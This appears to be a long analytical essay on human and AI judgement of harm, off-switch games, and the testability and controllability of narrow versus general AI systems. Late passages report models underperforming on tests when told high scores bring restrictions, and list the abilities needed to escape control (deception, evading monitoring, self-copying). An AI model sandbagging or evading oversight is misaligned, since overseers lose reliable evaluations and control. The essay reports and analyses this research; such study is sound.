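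Professional training doesn't guarantee agreement either. Jafari and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists used a shared rubric of eight safety and quality factors. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on the intraclass correlation, another statistic for which 1 is perfect agreement, and below the usual minimum of 0.40. They agreed most about responses concerning ADHD and least about responses concerning suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage. Three people are too few to represent psychiatry, but the result shows that qualified experts with the same instructions can reach very different verdicts.

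Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation are not interchangeable, and all three depend on the mix of cases, so small differences between these studies mean little. The large differences make sense. People can judge consistently whether a chatbot complied with a plainly harmful request because that is nearly a factual question, but judging whether a reply is patronising, or suits someone in despair, requires an opinion about how people should be treated.

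### How well models judge harm

Language models now do much of this labelling, because human raters are slow and expensive. In easy conditions, the models agree fairly closely with people. Two model judges in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* matched the final human verdict on whether a response was unsafe in 178 and 177 of 185 cases, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.76. Most of their mistakes were labelling safe responses as unsafe. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, the model judge agreed with one of the two human raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other.

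Automatic judges are much less accurate on material unlike their training data, a problem known as distribution shift. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier) with human labels on responses to prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than guessing. But all four were older models, and the test included only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People considered 78% of those responses harmless, so the sample was full of cases that tend to fool automatic judges. The result is therefore weak evidence of how they perform on ordinary conversations.

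In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges give the same verdict when only the wording of a response changes. The six judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Command A, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3 70B. They judged two sets of responses. The first gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, for instance in hiring. The second dealt with violence, crime and similar subjects. The researchers translated both sets into five languages and rewrote the first in ten styles without changing the substance.

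Verdicts often changed with the wording. On the rewritten advice, Gemini's safety verdicts matched only 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. It also called one response safe in English but unsafe in Hindi, and objected to the lack of a warning only in Hindi. Command A's verdicts matched 98% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.08. That low alpha is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because Command A called almost everything safe, and a few mismatches lower alpha sharply when nearly all verdicts are the same.

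The six judges also disagreed with one another. On the safety of English responses about violence and crime, alpha was 0.60. On regulated advice and decisions it was −0.04, even though their verdicts matched 74% of the time. Much of the disagreement there seems to come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labeled most of these responses unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. That is a defensible policy, and the study had no human labels to show which judge was right, so it measured consistency and not accuracy.

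Purpose-built filters also disagree about what is harmful. According to *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard each flagged between 14% and 20% of responses, but often different ones. Agreement between pairs of filters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others did, and more about chemical weapons and explosives, so a developer's choice of filter affects which harms are caught.

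*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 newer and more general models with 247 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers had the models write roughly 650,000 short stories and looked for traits that occurred together unusually often. In stories by 10 of the models, for example, characters with high incomes were disproportionately Jewish. People and models then rated, on a five-point scale, whether each of 1,580 such pairings reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each pairing. The table gives the correlation between several models' ratings and the human average, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together.

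| Model | Correlation with the human average |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4 | 0.46 |

The average of all 23 models scored 0.64, higher than any single model. Part of the remaining gap comes from imprecision in the human average, since each pairing had only eight raters, who often differed by a full point. A rough calculation suggests that even a perfect judge could not score much above 0.8.

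Compared with the British raters, models from American, European and Chinese companies tended to underrate the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income, and to slightly overrate the harm of those about gender. The models also agreed with one another more than people did, so replacing a human panel with several models would hide much of the disagreement among people. The human panel came from one country and was about 90% white, and Le Jeune and colleagues treat its ratings as a reference point, not as the moral truth.

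GPT-5.4 is far more capable than the 2024 model GPT-4o, but it matched the human ratings no better. Li and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to predict the ratings in PluriHarms. After seeing 100 of a person's ratings, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both missed by about 20 points out of 100. When they were given the group's average ratings instead, both missed by about 25 points, while random guesses missed by 39. Claude Opus 4 and the small open model Qwen3 8B also missed by about 20 points when they answered, but Opus 4 refused about 15% of the time and Qwen3 8B completed only two-thirds of the task. All these models predate Fable 5, and later ones may do better, but even a more capable model can't agree with everyone when people disagree among themselves.

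### Values, facts and foresight

A low kappa shows that raters disagree, but not why. They may have different values, one of them may be wrong about the facts, or nobody may be able to predict a response's consequences. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe two other reasons. Raters may misunderstand the task, for example by judging a whole conversation when the instructions ask only about the chatbot's response. Instructions may also be vague, for example by banning "offensive language" without specifying whether a teacher may quote it.

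Better training and clearer instructions can reduce mistakes and confusion, but they can't remove differences in values, and a majority vote only hides them. Oesterling and colleagues try to distinguish these causes of disagreement by finding the simple rules that best reproduce each rater's labels, using a list of 483 concepts that may appear in a text. They concede that ambiguity and differing values are often hard to separate, because clarifying an instruction usually means deciding whose view should prevail.

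The PluriHarms predictions probably reflect disagreement about values. The models predicted a person's ratings better from that person's earlier answers than from the group's average, so individuals differ in consistent ways and not only through carelessness. Jafari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the psychiatrists, whom they interviewed after the ratings. One approach put safety first, another put keeping the patient engaged first, and a third stressed the patient's culture. The researchers regard these as coherent but incompatible philosophies that no better rubric could reconcile. That may be too strong, because evidence about what happens to patients could in principle help to show whether a firm warning or a warm conversation is more likely to keep someone alive.

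Errors about facts are easier to identify when good evidence already exists. *US gynecologists' estimates and beliefs regarding ovarian cancer screening's effectiveness* reports a survey of 401 gynecologists five years after the results of a large trial were published. The researchers asked the doctors to estimate how effective screening is, then showed them a summary of the trial. Just over half said it changed their minds, and that group's average estimate of the lives saved fell from 14.2 per 1,000 women screened to 0.4. The other 194 said the evidence did not change their estimates, although between 28% and 96% of them, depending on the question, had given answers that conflicted with it.

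Other doctors make similar mistakes about ordinary treatments. Most of the 542 clinicians surveyed for *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients* greatly overestimated the benefits of common therapies, and those who expected more benefit were more likely to treat similar patients. *GPs' understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions* found that British family doctors overestimated both benefits and harms, whereas an earlier review had found that clinicians tend to underestimate harms. Such errors could lead doctors to make poor decisions even if they agreed perfectly about the value of a longer life. If they all made the same error, agreement statistics would not detect it.

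Rating prompts doesn't test foresight, because nobody checks what happens afterwards. Studies of forecasting come closer, and one of the most relevant results is from the psychiatrists' own field. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance. Those clinicians could draw on a patient's history and manner, which someone rating a single chatbot response cannot.

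Forecasting tournaments cover a wider range of events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both were poor at predicting progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests. The experts gave 21%, 25% and 44%, and the superforecasters 9%, 7% and 20%. Knowledge of the field evidently helped with these questions, but even the experts thought each result was less likely than not.

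Machines are now competitive with people at this kind of forecasting. The institute also runs ForecastBench, which asks people and AI systems for the probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. It reports accuracy as a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast for an event that then happens scores 0.09. In October 2025, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. By July 2026 the institute had concluded that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but did not claim that they were ahead.

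In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the institute compares steadily improving models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The company has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on another leaderboard, FutureEval. Even so, the best AI systems now seem close to the best human forecasters and well ahead of the general public. Models had already overtaken the public on ForecastBench by October 2025.

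These contests test only part of the foresight that avoiding harm requires. ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and financial prices, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. These questions are about whether something will happen. A system choosing between actions needs to predict what each one would cause, and it sees only the result of the one it takes.

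## Does poor judgement of harm justify limiting machines?

Psychiatrists disagree about what a chatbot should tell someone in despair, and gynaecologists have greatly overestimated how many lives their own screening saves. Some people conclude from evidence like this that machines should do only limited jobs. The full argument runs as follows:

1. People judge harm poorly. They disagree about it and often fail to foresee it.
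2. Machines learn what is harmful from people, or depend on people to check what they have learned.
3. Therefore nobody can trust or verify a machine's judgement of harm.
4. Therefore people should confine machines to tasks that need little such judgement.

### Who makes the argument

The closest published version is in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018). The paper replies to "machine ethicists", researchers who want to give robots moral reasoning so that the robots can cope with situations their designers didn't foresee. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather restrict where such a machine works. They point out that AlphaGo's unpredictable moves raise no moral problem because the program only plays Go. They add that if someone did build a machine that discovered new moral truths, people would have to "accept on faith that machines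 are better than we are".

They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, but they don't conclude that every machine should be narrow. They accept autonomous robots in hospitals as long as people make the moral decisions. One of their examples is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives are at stake, but the human operator decides what to do.

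Members of the public raise similar doubts. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* (2025), 16 participants (19%) had concerns about robots and morality. Many of them asked how a robot could find the right moral path when people can't agree on one.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He wrote in 1976 that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The longer passage in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) shows that he thought a computer might reach correct decisions in court or in psychiatry, but on grounds that no human being should accept, so better accuracy would not have changed his mind.

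The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished "reckoning", the calculation that computers do well, from "judgment", which requires ethical commitment and caring about the world. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his fear that people will rely on reckoning where a situation needs judgement. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) objects that Smith's standard, which many human decisions would also fail, is highly idealised and gives less guidance than he thought about when to use AI.

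### Can a machine judge better than its teachers?

A machine trained on poor judgements doesn't necessarily judge poorly. Suppose that raters label 10,000 requests and get a fifth of them wrong through tiredness or haste. If the mistakes are random, they have no pattern for a model to learn, so it can learn the pattern in the correct labels and end up more accurate than the raters.

Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation and usually study it by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. *DC-W2S* (2026) cites earlier work in which the strong models outperformed the weak ones that supervised them. In *Trust Functions* (2026), researchers trained a small network to predict which of a weak model's labels were correct, based on that model's internal activity. They then trained a strong model only on the labels that seemed trustworthy. On world knowledge, quantitative reasoning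 and strategy games, strong models trained this way matched, and sometimes beat, those trained on the true answers.

Errors that raters share are harder for a model to overcome. If every rater mistakes a pitying reply to a disabled person for a kind one, the labels will consistently mark it as kind, and a model that learns them well will repeat the mistake. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) warns that supervision can be systematically wrong, which limits how far the model can improve. In subjects such as mathematics, researchers can measure a model's progress against correct answers, but many questions about harm have no such answers. The experiments therefore show that poor labels need not produce poor judgement, but they do not show that today's models judge harm better than people do.

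### The problem of checking

Suppose a model judges harm better than the people who taught it, and it disagrees with a panel of doctors about how to answer a suicidal patient. Its answer may account for something the doctors missed, or it may be wrong. If the doctors' opinion is the only test, they will mark the model down whenever its answer is better than theirs.

The argument is therefore stronger when it rests on the difficulty of verification than when it rests on the quality of the training labels. The experiments with student models count against the claim that training on people's poor judgements must produce machines that judge badly. But even if a machine judged harm very well, people might be unable to confirm it, and this problem may get worse as machines improve. Companies already use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues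 (2026) warn in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself as a result.

In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), Scott Robbins argues that people should not delegate evaluations to machines, partly because such outputs "cannot be evaluated for efficacy". A biopsy can show whether a program was right to flag a tumour, but no comparable test shows whether a program was right to call a joke cruel.

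This would go too far if applied to every judgement of harm. Much of judging harm is prediction, which can often be checked against results. For example, a hospital can count how many patients fall after a program rates them safe to walk alone. But results alone often can't show whether a decision harmed a particular person, as with treatments A and B, which had the same recovery rate. People who agree on the facts may also weigh them differently.

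People can sometimes check part of a judgement when they can't check all of it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* describes a method in which a weak model only criticises a stronger model's answer, without labelling it right or wrong. The strong model uses the criticism to improve, and is then trained to do as well without it. This worked on tests of reasoning and alignment, as long as the criticism wasn't misleading. Similarly, a nurse who couldn't draw up a treatment plan might still notice that one ignores an allergy. Such checks catch oversights, but they don't settle questions of value, such as how much pain a longer life is worth.

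The need to verify a system's work is also a reason to limit particular outputs more than to limit breadth. A program that only ranks patients for liver transplants is very narrow, yet nobody can test whether its ranking is fair without first deciding what fairness requires. When a general-purpose model sorts a folder of invoices, an accountant can check its work in minutes.

### Why trust people instead?

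People have the same faults, yet institutions give doctors, judges and parents broad discretion. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that society does restrict people who do serious wrong, for example by imprisoning them, and that most of us assume a random person won't intentionally hurt us. This answers the worry about malice but not about error, since most of the doctors who overestimated the benefits of treatment presumably meant well.

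In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) calls a more direct challenge the Better Decision Argument. It holds that people have a right to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it, but not to a human one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine could be better only if there were a standard of moral truth to measure it against, and that every account of how people might know such truths faces serious objections. But a partial standard is enough for some comparisons. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument for military robots that would never rape or pillage. On almost any moral theory, a soldier who never did those things would be better than one who did, so this comparison doesn't require solving the hard dilemmas first.

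Refusing to delegate also has drawbacks. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson argue that ethics means taking the best action, not just preventing harm, and that there are too few people to do all the necessary work. A care robot with imperfect judgement might still be better than no carer at all. But Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise the concern that if machines took over moral decisions, people might get worse at making them. Many philosophers think that practising moral judgement is part of a good life.

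Whether people or machines judge harm better, a machine's mistakes differ from a person's in scale and speed. A doctor with a mistaken view of harm affects her own patients, while a popular model can apply the same view to millions of people. A software agent can also take hundreds of actions before anyone has read a description of the first.

Models are also more likely than people to make the same errors. If two doctors each miss 10% of dangerous cases independently, both will miss only 1%. Two copies of one model may miss the same 10%, in which case the second opinion adds nothing. Using different models helps less than one might hope, since models from different companies agreed with one another about harmful stereotypes more than people did. However, a developer, unlike a medical school, can test a model on thousands of cases before release and correct every copy at once.

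Finally, it is often unclear who should answer for a machine's mistake. Bengio and Kankanhalli's group describe responsibility for managing the risks of AI agents as spread across developers, the organisations that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) note in *The Testimony Gap* that most people who have considered the matter think machines can't be moral agents, so responsibility must always rest with a human. They argue that this also affects when people may treat a machine's output as a reason to believe something. A doctor can lose her licence for carelessly telling a patient that a lump is harmless, but a program that gives the same answer holds no licence, and its developer may never have heard of the patient.

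These differences justify more caution with machines than with people of similar ability, but not all of them are reasons to prefer narrow systems. A narrow program that every hospital uses has both scale and correlated error, while a general assistant with one careful user has much less of either.

### Leaving the hard cases to people

Critics of the argument also point out that most decisions are easy. People disagree most about borderline cases, as Li and colleagues found, so a machine could handle the clear cases and leave the rest to people.

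For this to work, the machine has to recognise which cases are hard. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, who thinks that any ordinary situation can turn into a moral dilemma. An assistant that books restaurants seldom faces one, but it would if a user who had mentioned a drinking problem asked for a table at a wine bar. A machine also can't treat every possible harm as a hard case. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) observes that any action could lead to harm, so a machine without a threshold for likely harm couldn't perform even basic tasks.

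Researchers have used assistance games to study when a machine should ask. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines such a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what determines it. The robot begins with probabilities for what the person might want and updates them by watching the person. Because the reward is shared, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, and a designer does not have to program either behaviour.

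Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this idea to ask when a robot would let someone turn it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. Let U be the action's value to the person and π(U) the probability that the person allows it. Switching off has a value of 0. The robot's incentive to wait is then

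Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value, given what the robot knows. The formula compares waiting with the better of the other two choices. Suppose the robot puts a 70% chance on the action being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance on its being worth −10.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a person who is always right | 7 |
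| Wait for a person who is right 90% of the time | 6 |
| Wait for a person who is right 60% of the time | 3 |

If the person always chooses correctly, waiting keeps the gains and avoids the losses, so Δ is 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative with a fully rational person, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. With a person who is right only 60% of the time, Δ is −1 and the robot does better by acting at once. In this example, where the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting is better only if the person is right more than 70% of the time, which is the robot's own chance of being right.

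This is a problem for the reply that machines should ask people, because the original argument starts from the premise that people judge harm poorly. The worse they judge it, the less reason a robot of this kind has to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. Their model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive. But that assumption is least safe where people misjudge serious harms, as clinicians do when they try to predict suicide.

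*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has little incentive to defer to an imperfect person if it is very sure what that person wants, and that it will ask too often to be of much use if it is very unsure. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot can remain under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want. A network that outputs a single confident answer doesn't represent that uncertainty.

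If a machine knows things that a person doesn't, it may not be worthwhile for the machine to wait for the person's approval, even if the person is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The user knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

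| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which yields an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, which could crash the computer. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the user knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, it could again leave the decision to the user. Telling the user everything is realistic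 when the assistant has observed one fact about a piece of code, but much less so when it has read thousands of documents.

Questions also take up people's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that takes account of the user's effort in reading and answering questions, and of the harm from a wrong action. Users can adjust how much each of these counts, so someone might accept more questions about medicines than about music. But in the experiments, a language model simulated the user and was given the user's preferences in advance, while real users may not have decided what they want.

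All these models also concern what the person in charge wants, but harm often falls on someone else. If a landlord asks an assistant to draft a misleading letter to a tenant, he can clearly answer every question about his preferences, and the letter would still mislead the tenant.

### Settling disputes without agreement

Societies make rules even when people disagree about harm. Legislators set a speed limit that some drivers think is too high and others think is too low, and most people who disagree with it still obey. Courts decide individual disputes, and the losing side can appeal. A machine could follow such rules too, and Etzioni suggested holding AI systems to the laws that apply to their operators.

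This is a good reply to one version of the argument. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, who thinks there is no point in programming a machine with an ethical theory because people will never all agree on one. But citizens don't need to share an ethical theory to accept a decision from a legislature or a court. They could likewise accept a machine's rules if they accept the procedure that produced them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves suggest that public trust could rest on codes of conduct for designers, or on standards and certificates like those for fair-trade goods.

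But the law leaves many decisions open. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Pouring it is legal, so the robot needs something besides the law to decide whether to do it. Legal rules also contain words such as "reasonable", which someone has to interpret on the spot, and courts usually step in only after the damage is done. Institutions work best when they can examine a defined activity in advance and hold someone responsible for the result. Both are easier with a product that has one stated use than with an assistant that may do almost anything.

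### The care robot and the steep walk

A robot that cares for the elderly may have to make judgements about harm, even though its job seems limited. An essay on Asimov's laws in The Conversation describes robots that fetch and carry, remind people to take their medicine and raise the alarm in an emergency. If one of these robots looks after an 82-year-old woman who decides to take a steep walk, should it stop her?

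Asimov's First Law would require the robot to intervene, because it forbids letting her come to harm through inaction. The essay disagrees, arguing that a robot meant to help her live independently has to accept some risk-taking, because she may rationally prefer the after-effects of a fall to a life of constant monitoring. As long as a competent adult's decision leads only to minor injury, the essay argues, the robot should respect it, neither preventing her from going nor telling anyone else.

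This is a sensible principle, but the robot has to make several further judgements to apply it. It doesn't know beforehand whether a fall would cause a bruise or a broken hip, so it needs a threshold for risk. Suppose one walk in 1,000 ends in a serious fall. Few people would stop her for that, but if she goes every day, the chance of at least one serious fall within a year is about 30%. Better sensors wouldn't settle whether the robot should consider the single walk or the whole year. It also has to weigh the danger of walking against the exercise and pleasure she would miss and the risks of staying at home.

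Someone must also decide whether she is competent. The robot ought to treat a healthy woman's choice differently from a toddler's, but in the early stages of dementia she may be able to decide on some days and not on others. Asking her helps establish facts, such as whether she knows the path is icy or would be glad of company, but it doesn't help decide whether her answer should count. If the robot consults the daughter who pays for it, it has already taken a side, because telling others is one of the things the essay says a robot should not do.

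So even a narrow task can demand a contested judgement. Designers can reduce the number of these judgements by making the robot even narrower. A robot that can't lock the door or stand in her way can't decide to keep her in, and one that doesn't fetch drinks never has to decide whether to bring her a fourth glass of wine. She can discuss the few remaining decisions with her family and the supplier while she is still well, and the robot can follow the settings they agree on.

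A simpler device also does less for her. A basic fall alarm would not warn her about the ice. It would still need a setting for what to do when it detects a fall and she says she is fine, and she and her daughter may want different settings.

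## Why might a narrow system be easier to control?

The maker of a fall alarm for elderly people can fairly easily measure how often it fails. Volunteers can wear the alarm while they fall, stumble or sit down heavily, and engineers can count its mistakes. A general assistant is much harder to test because nobody can list everything people will ask it to do. This engineering argument for narrow systems would apply even if everyone agreed about what counts as harm.

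### Testing a defined task

A clean test record limits how high a system's failure rate is likely to be. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

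p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 3/n, because at any higher rate testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

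If the system fails once, showing a rate below one in a million takes about 4.7 million trials instead of three million. A standard this strict can be reasonable for a widely used product. If an alarm classified 1,000 movements a day for each of 100,000 customers, it would make 100 mistakes a day even at a rate of one in a million. Software that reads archived scans can process three million of them fairly quickly, provided that doctors have labelled them. Physical trials take much longer, which is why the makers of driverless cars need so many miles of driving.

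The rule works only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose every volunteer fell from a standing position, but 1% of falls in real homes are slides out of a wheelchair, and the alarm misses a tenth of those. The alarm could pass three million trials and still miss one real fall in 1,000, a thousand times the rate engineers would infer from the test. More trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The trials must also be independent, so engineers learn much less from 10,000 recordings of the same ten volunteers than from recordings of 10,000 people.

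The maker of a narrow product can at least describe the conditions it will be used in, test it on a sample of them, and test it again when they change. A general-purpose system has no fixed conditions of use, because users invent new tasks and companies connect it to new tools. Last month's requests may not represent next month's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that standard tests miss the risks of new fields and tasks, and that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low.

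General models may also behave differently because they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. If testing changes a system's behaviour, repeating the trials won't show how it behaves in normal use. A fall alarm can't adjust its behaviour in this way because it has no information about whether it is being tested.

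An organisation can partly solve these problems by limiting the system to one task. A hospital that uses a chatbot only to sort letters into five categories can take 3,000 letters from its archive, ask staff to sort them, and count the chatbot's errors. The result applies to that version of the model and that hospital's letters, and does not measure the quality of the model's medical advice.

### What police forces lose with general-purpose AI

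Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that building a narrow tool forces developers to answer questions about safety. To train a program that estimates whether someone will reoffend, developers must define the outcome, collect labelled cases and measure errors. A police force that adopts a general-purpose model can skip these steps and write a prompt.

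| | Narrow tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Developers count errors against known outcomes | A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true |
| Bias | Auditors compare error rates between groups | Bias may lie in the wording, such as "aggressive" for one group and "distressed" for another |
| Explainability | Analysts vary the inputs to see which ones change the score | The model writes a plausible explanation that may not reflect how it reached its answer |
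| Accountability | The tool supplies a score and an officer decides what to do | The model does the officer's analysis, so it is harder to say who judged what |

They cite experiments to support several of these points. Language models that passed standard tests for bias still associated race with criminality and weapons when researchers tested them indirectly. In a study of political persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants, techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

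Relins and Birks don't think human review solves the problem. An officer who receives a risk score can add what she knows about the case, but she can find out what a fluent summary of 200 pages omits only by reading all 200, which is the work the model was supposed to save her. A summary that seems routine may also turn out to matter a great deal, for example if a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to act on a concern about a child.

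They recommend that police forces prefer narrow tools where these are viable, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers can test them properly on specific police tasks. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence was good enough. Any product built on a general-purpose model would count as general-purpose, however narrow it looked, as would any process in which such a model performed even one step.

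This last rule seems too strict. If a model only marks whether a witness statement mentions a knife, a police force can compare its yes-or-no answers with human readings of a random sample of old statements. The force can measure the error rate this way even if the model is general, though a new version would need a new test. Checking can also be quicker than Relins and Birks suggest, since an officer can confirm in seconds that a quoted sentence appears in a statement. Their argument is much stronger for reports and intelligence summaries, which have no single correct version. They acknowledge that narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice, but people know this partly because researchers could measure the errors.

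### Fewer abilities to misuse or escape with

A thief who steals the software from a fall alarm can only use it to detect falls, whereas a capable general model could help the thief write code, do chemistry and write fraudulent emails. Aguirre points out in *Keep The Future Human* that anyone with enough money could already hire chemists to make a weapon, but would have to find them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A general model without safeguards removes both obstacles. However, the benefit of narrowness depends on which abilities are missing, since a system that could only design poisons would still be very dangerous.

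Abilities can also combine in ways that nobody tested. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that operations that seem safe individually may be harmful together. An agent with 5 tools has 10 possible pairs of tools to check, and one with 50 has 1,225, not counting longer sequences.

An AI system would need many abilities to escape human control. Those listed in the *International AI Safety Report* include planning and acting alone, deceiving people, inferring what they believe, recognising its own situation, evading monitoring, persuading people and making copies of itself. A system would probably have to combine several of these over a long period while people tried to stop it. A chess program has almost none of them, so it would still be far from able to escape even if its developers accidentally gave it one more.

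This safety margin shrinks as systems become more general, because the same training can improve many abilities at once. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI agents couldn't yet work alone for long enough to escape control. By November, Fable 5.2 had coordinated its sub-agents for eight days. Working for long periods is only one of the abilities an agent would need to escape, and experts disagree about which combination would be enough. A system competent only at programming and hacking might be able to copy itself without being good at persuasion.

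The evidence about these abilities is still weak. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties linked to loss of control, covering models released up to mid-2025. They rated six properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception and self-preservation. The evidence on autonomous replication conflicted, and the evidence on situational awareness leaned slightly against models having it. These ratings describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. None of the studies gave strong grounds for assuming that its results would hold in real use, which is the same weakness that undermines the 3/n rule.

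### Inspection and containment

Aguirre wants guarantees that autonomous systems will stay within their limits. A guarantee, in his sense, is a probability together with a reason to believe it. A clean test record is one such reason, but a mathematical proof would be a stronger one. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a person can always shut the program down. Aguirre hopes AI will make such proofs possible for much larger programs.

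How easily engineers can check a system depends more on its size and design than on its breadth. A rule with three yes-or-no inputs has 8 possible cases, which an engineer can check by hand. With 20 inputs there are about a million cases, which a computer can check, but with 300 there are more cases than atoms in the visible universe. AlphaFold is narrow, yet it is a large neural network that nobody can read like a rulebook. Engineers can also put a general model inside a short program that they have verified. A hospital might let a model recommend doses while a few lines of code prevent the infusion pump from exceeding a maximum. The proof would show that the pump stays within the maximum, but not that any dose below it was sensible.

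A narrow system's failures also tend to stay within its own task. If a fall alarm breaks, a separate medicine reminder still works, whereas a single fault in an assistant that handles falls, medicines and bank payments can affect all three. Mitchell and colleagues describe an agent that has access to phone conversations and social media, and so could publish intimate details without anyone's consent.

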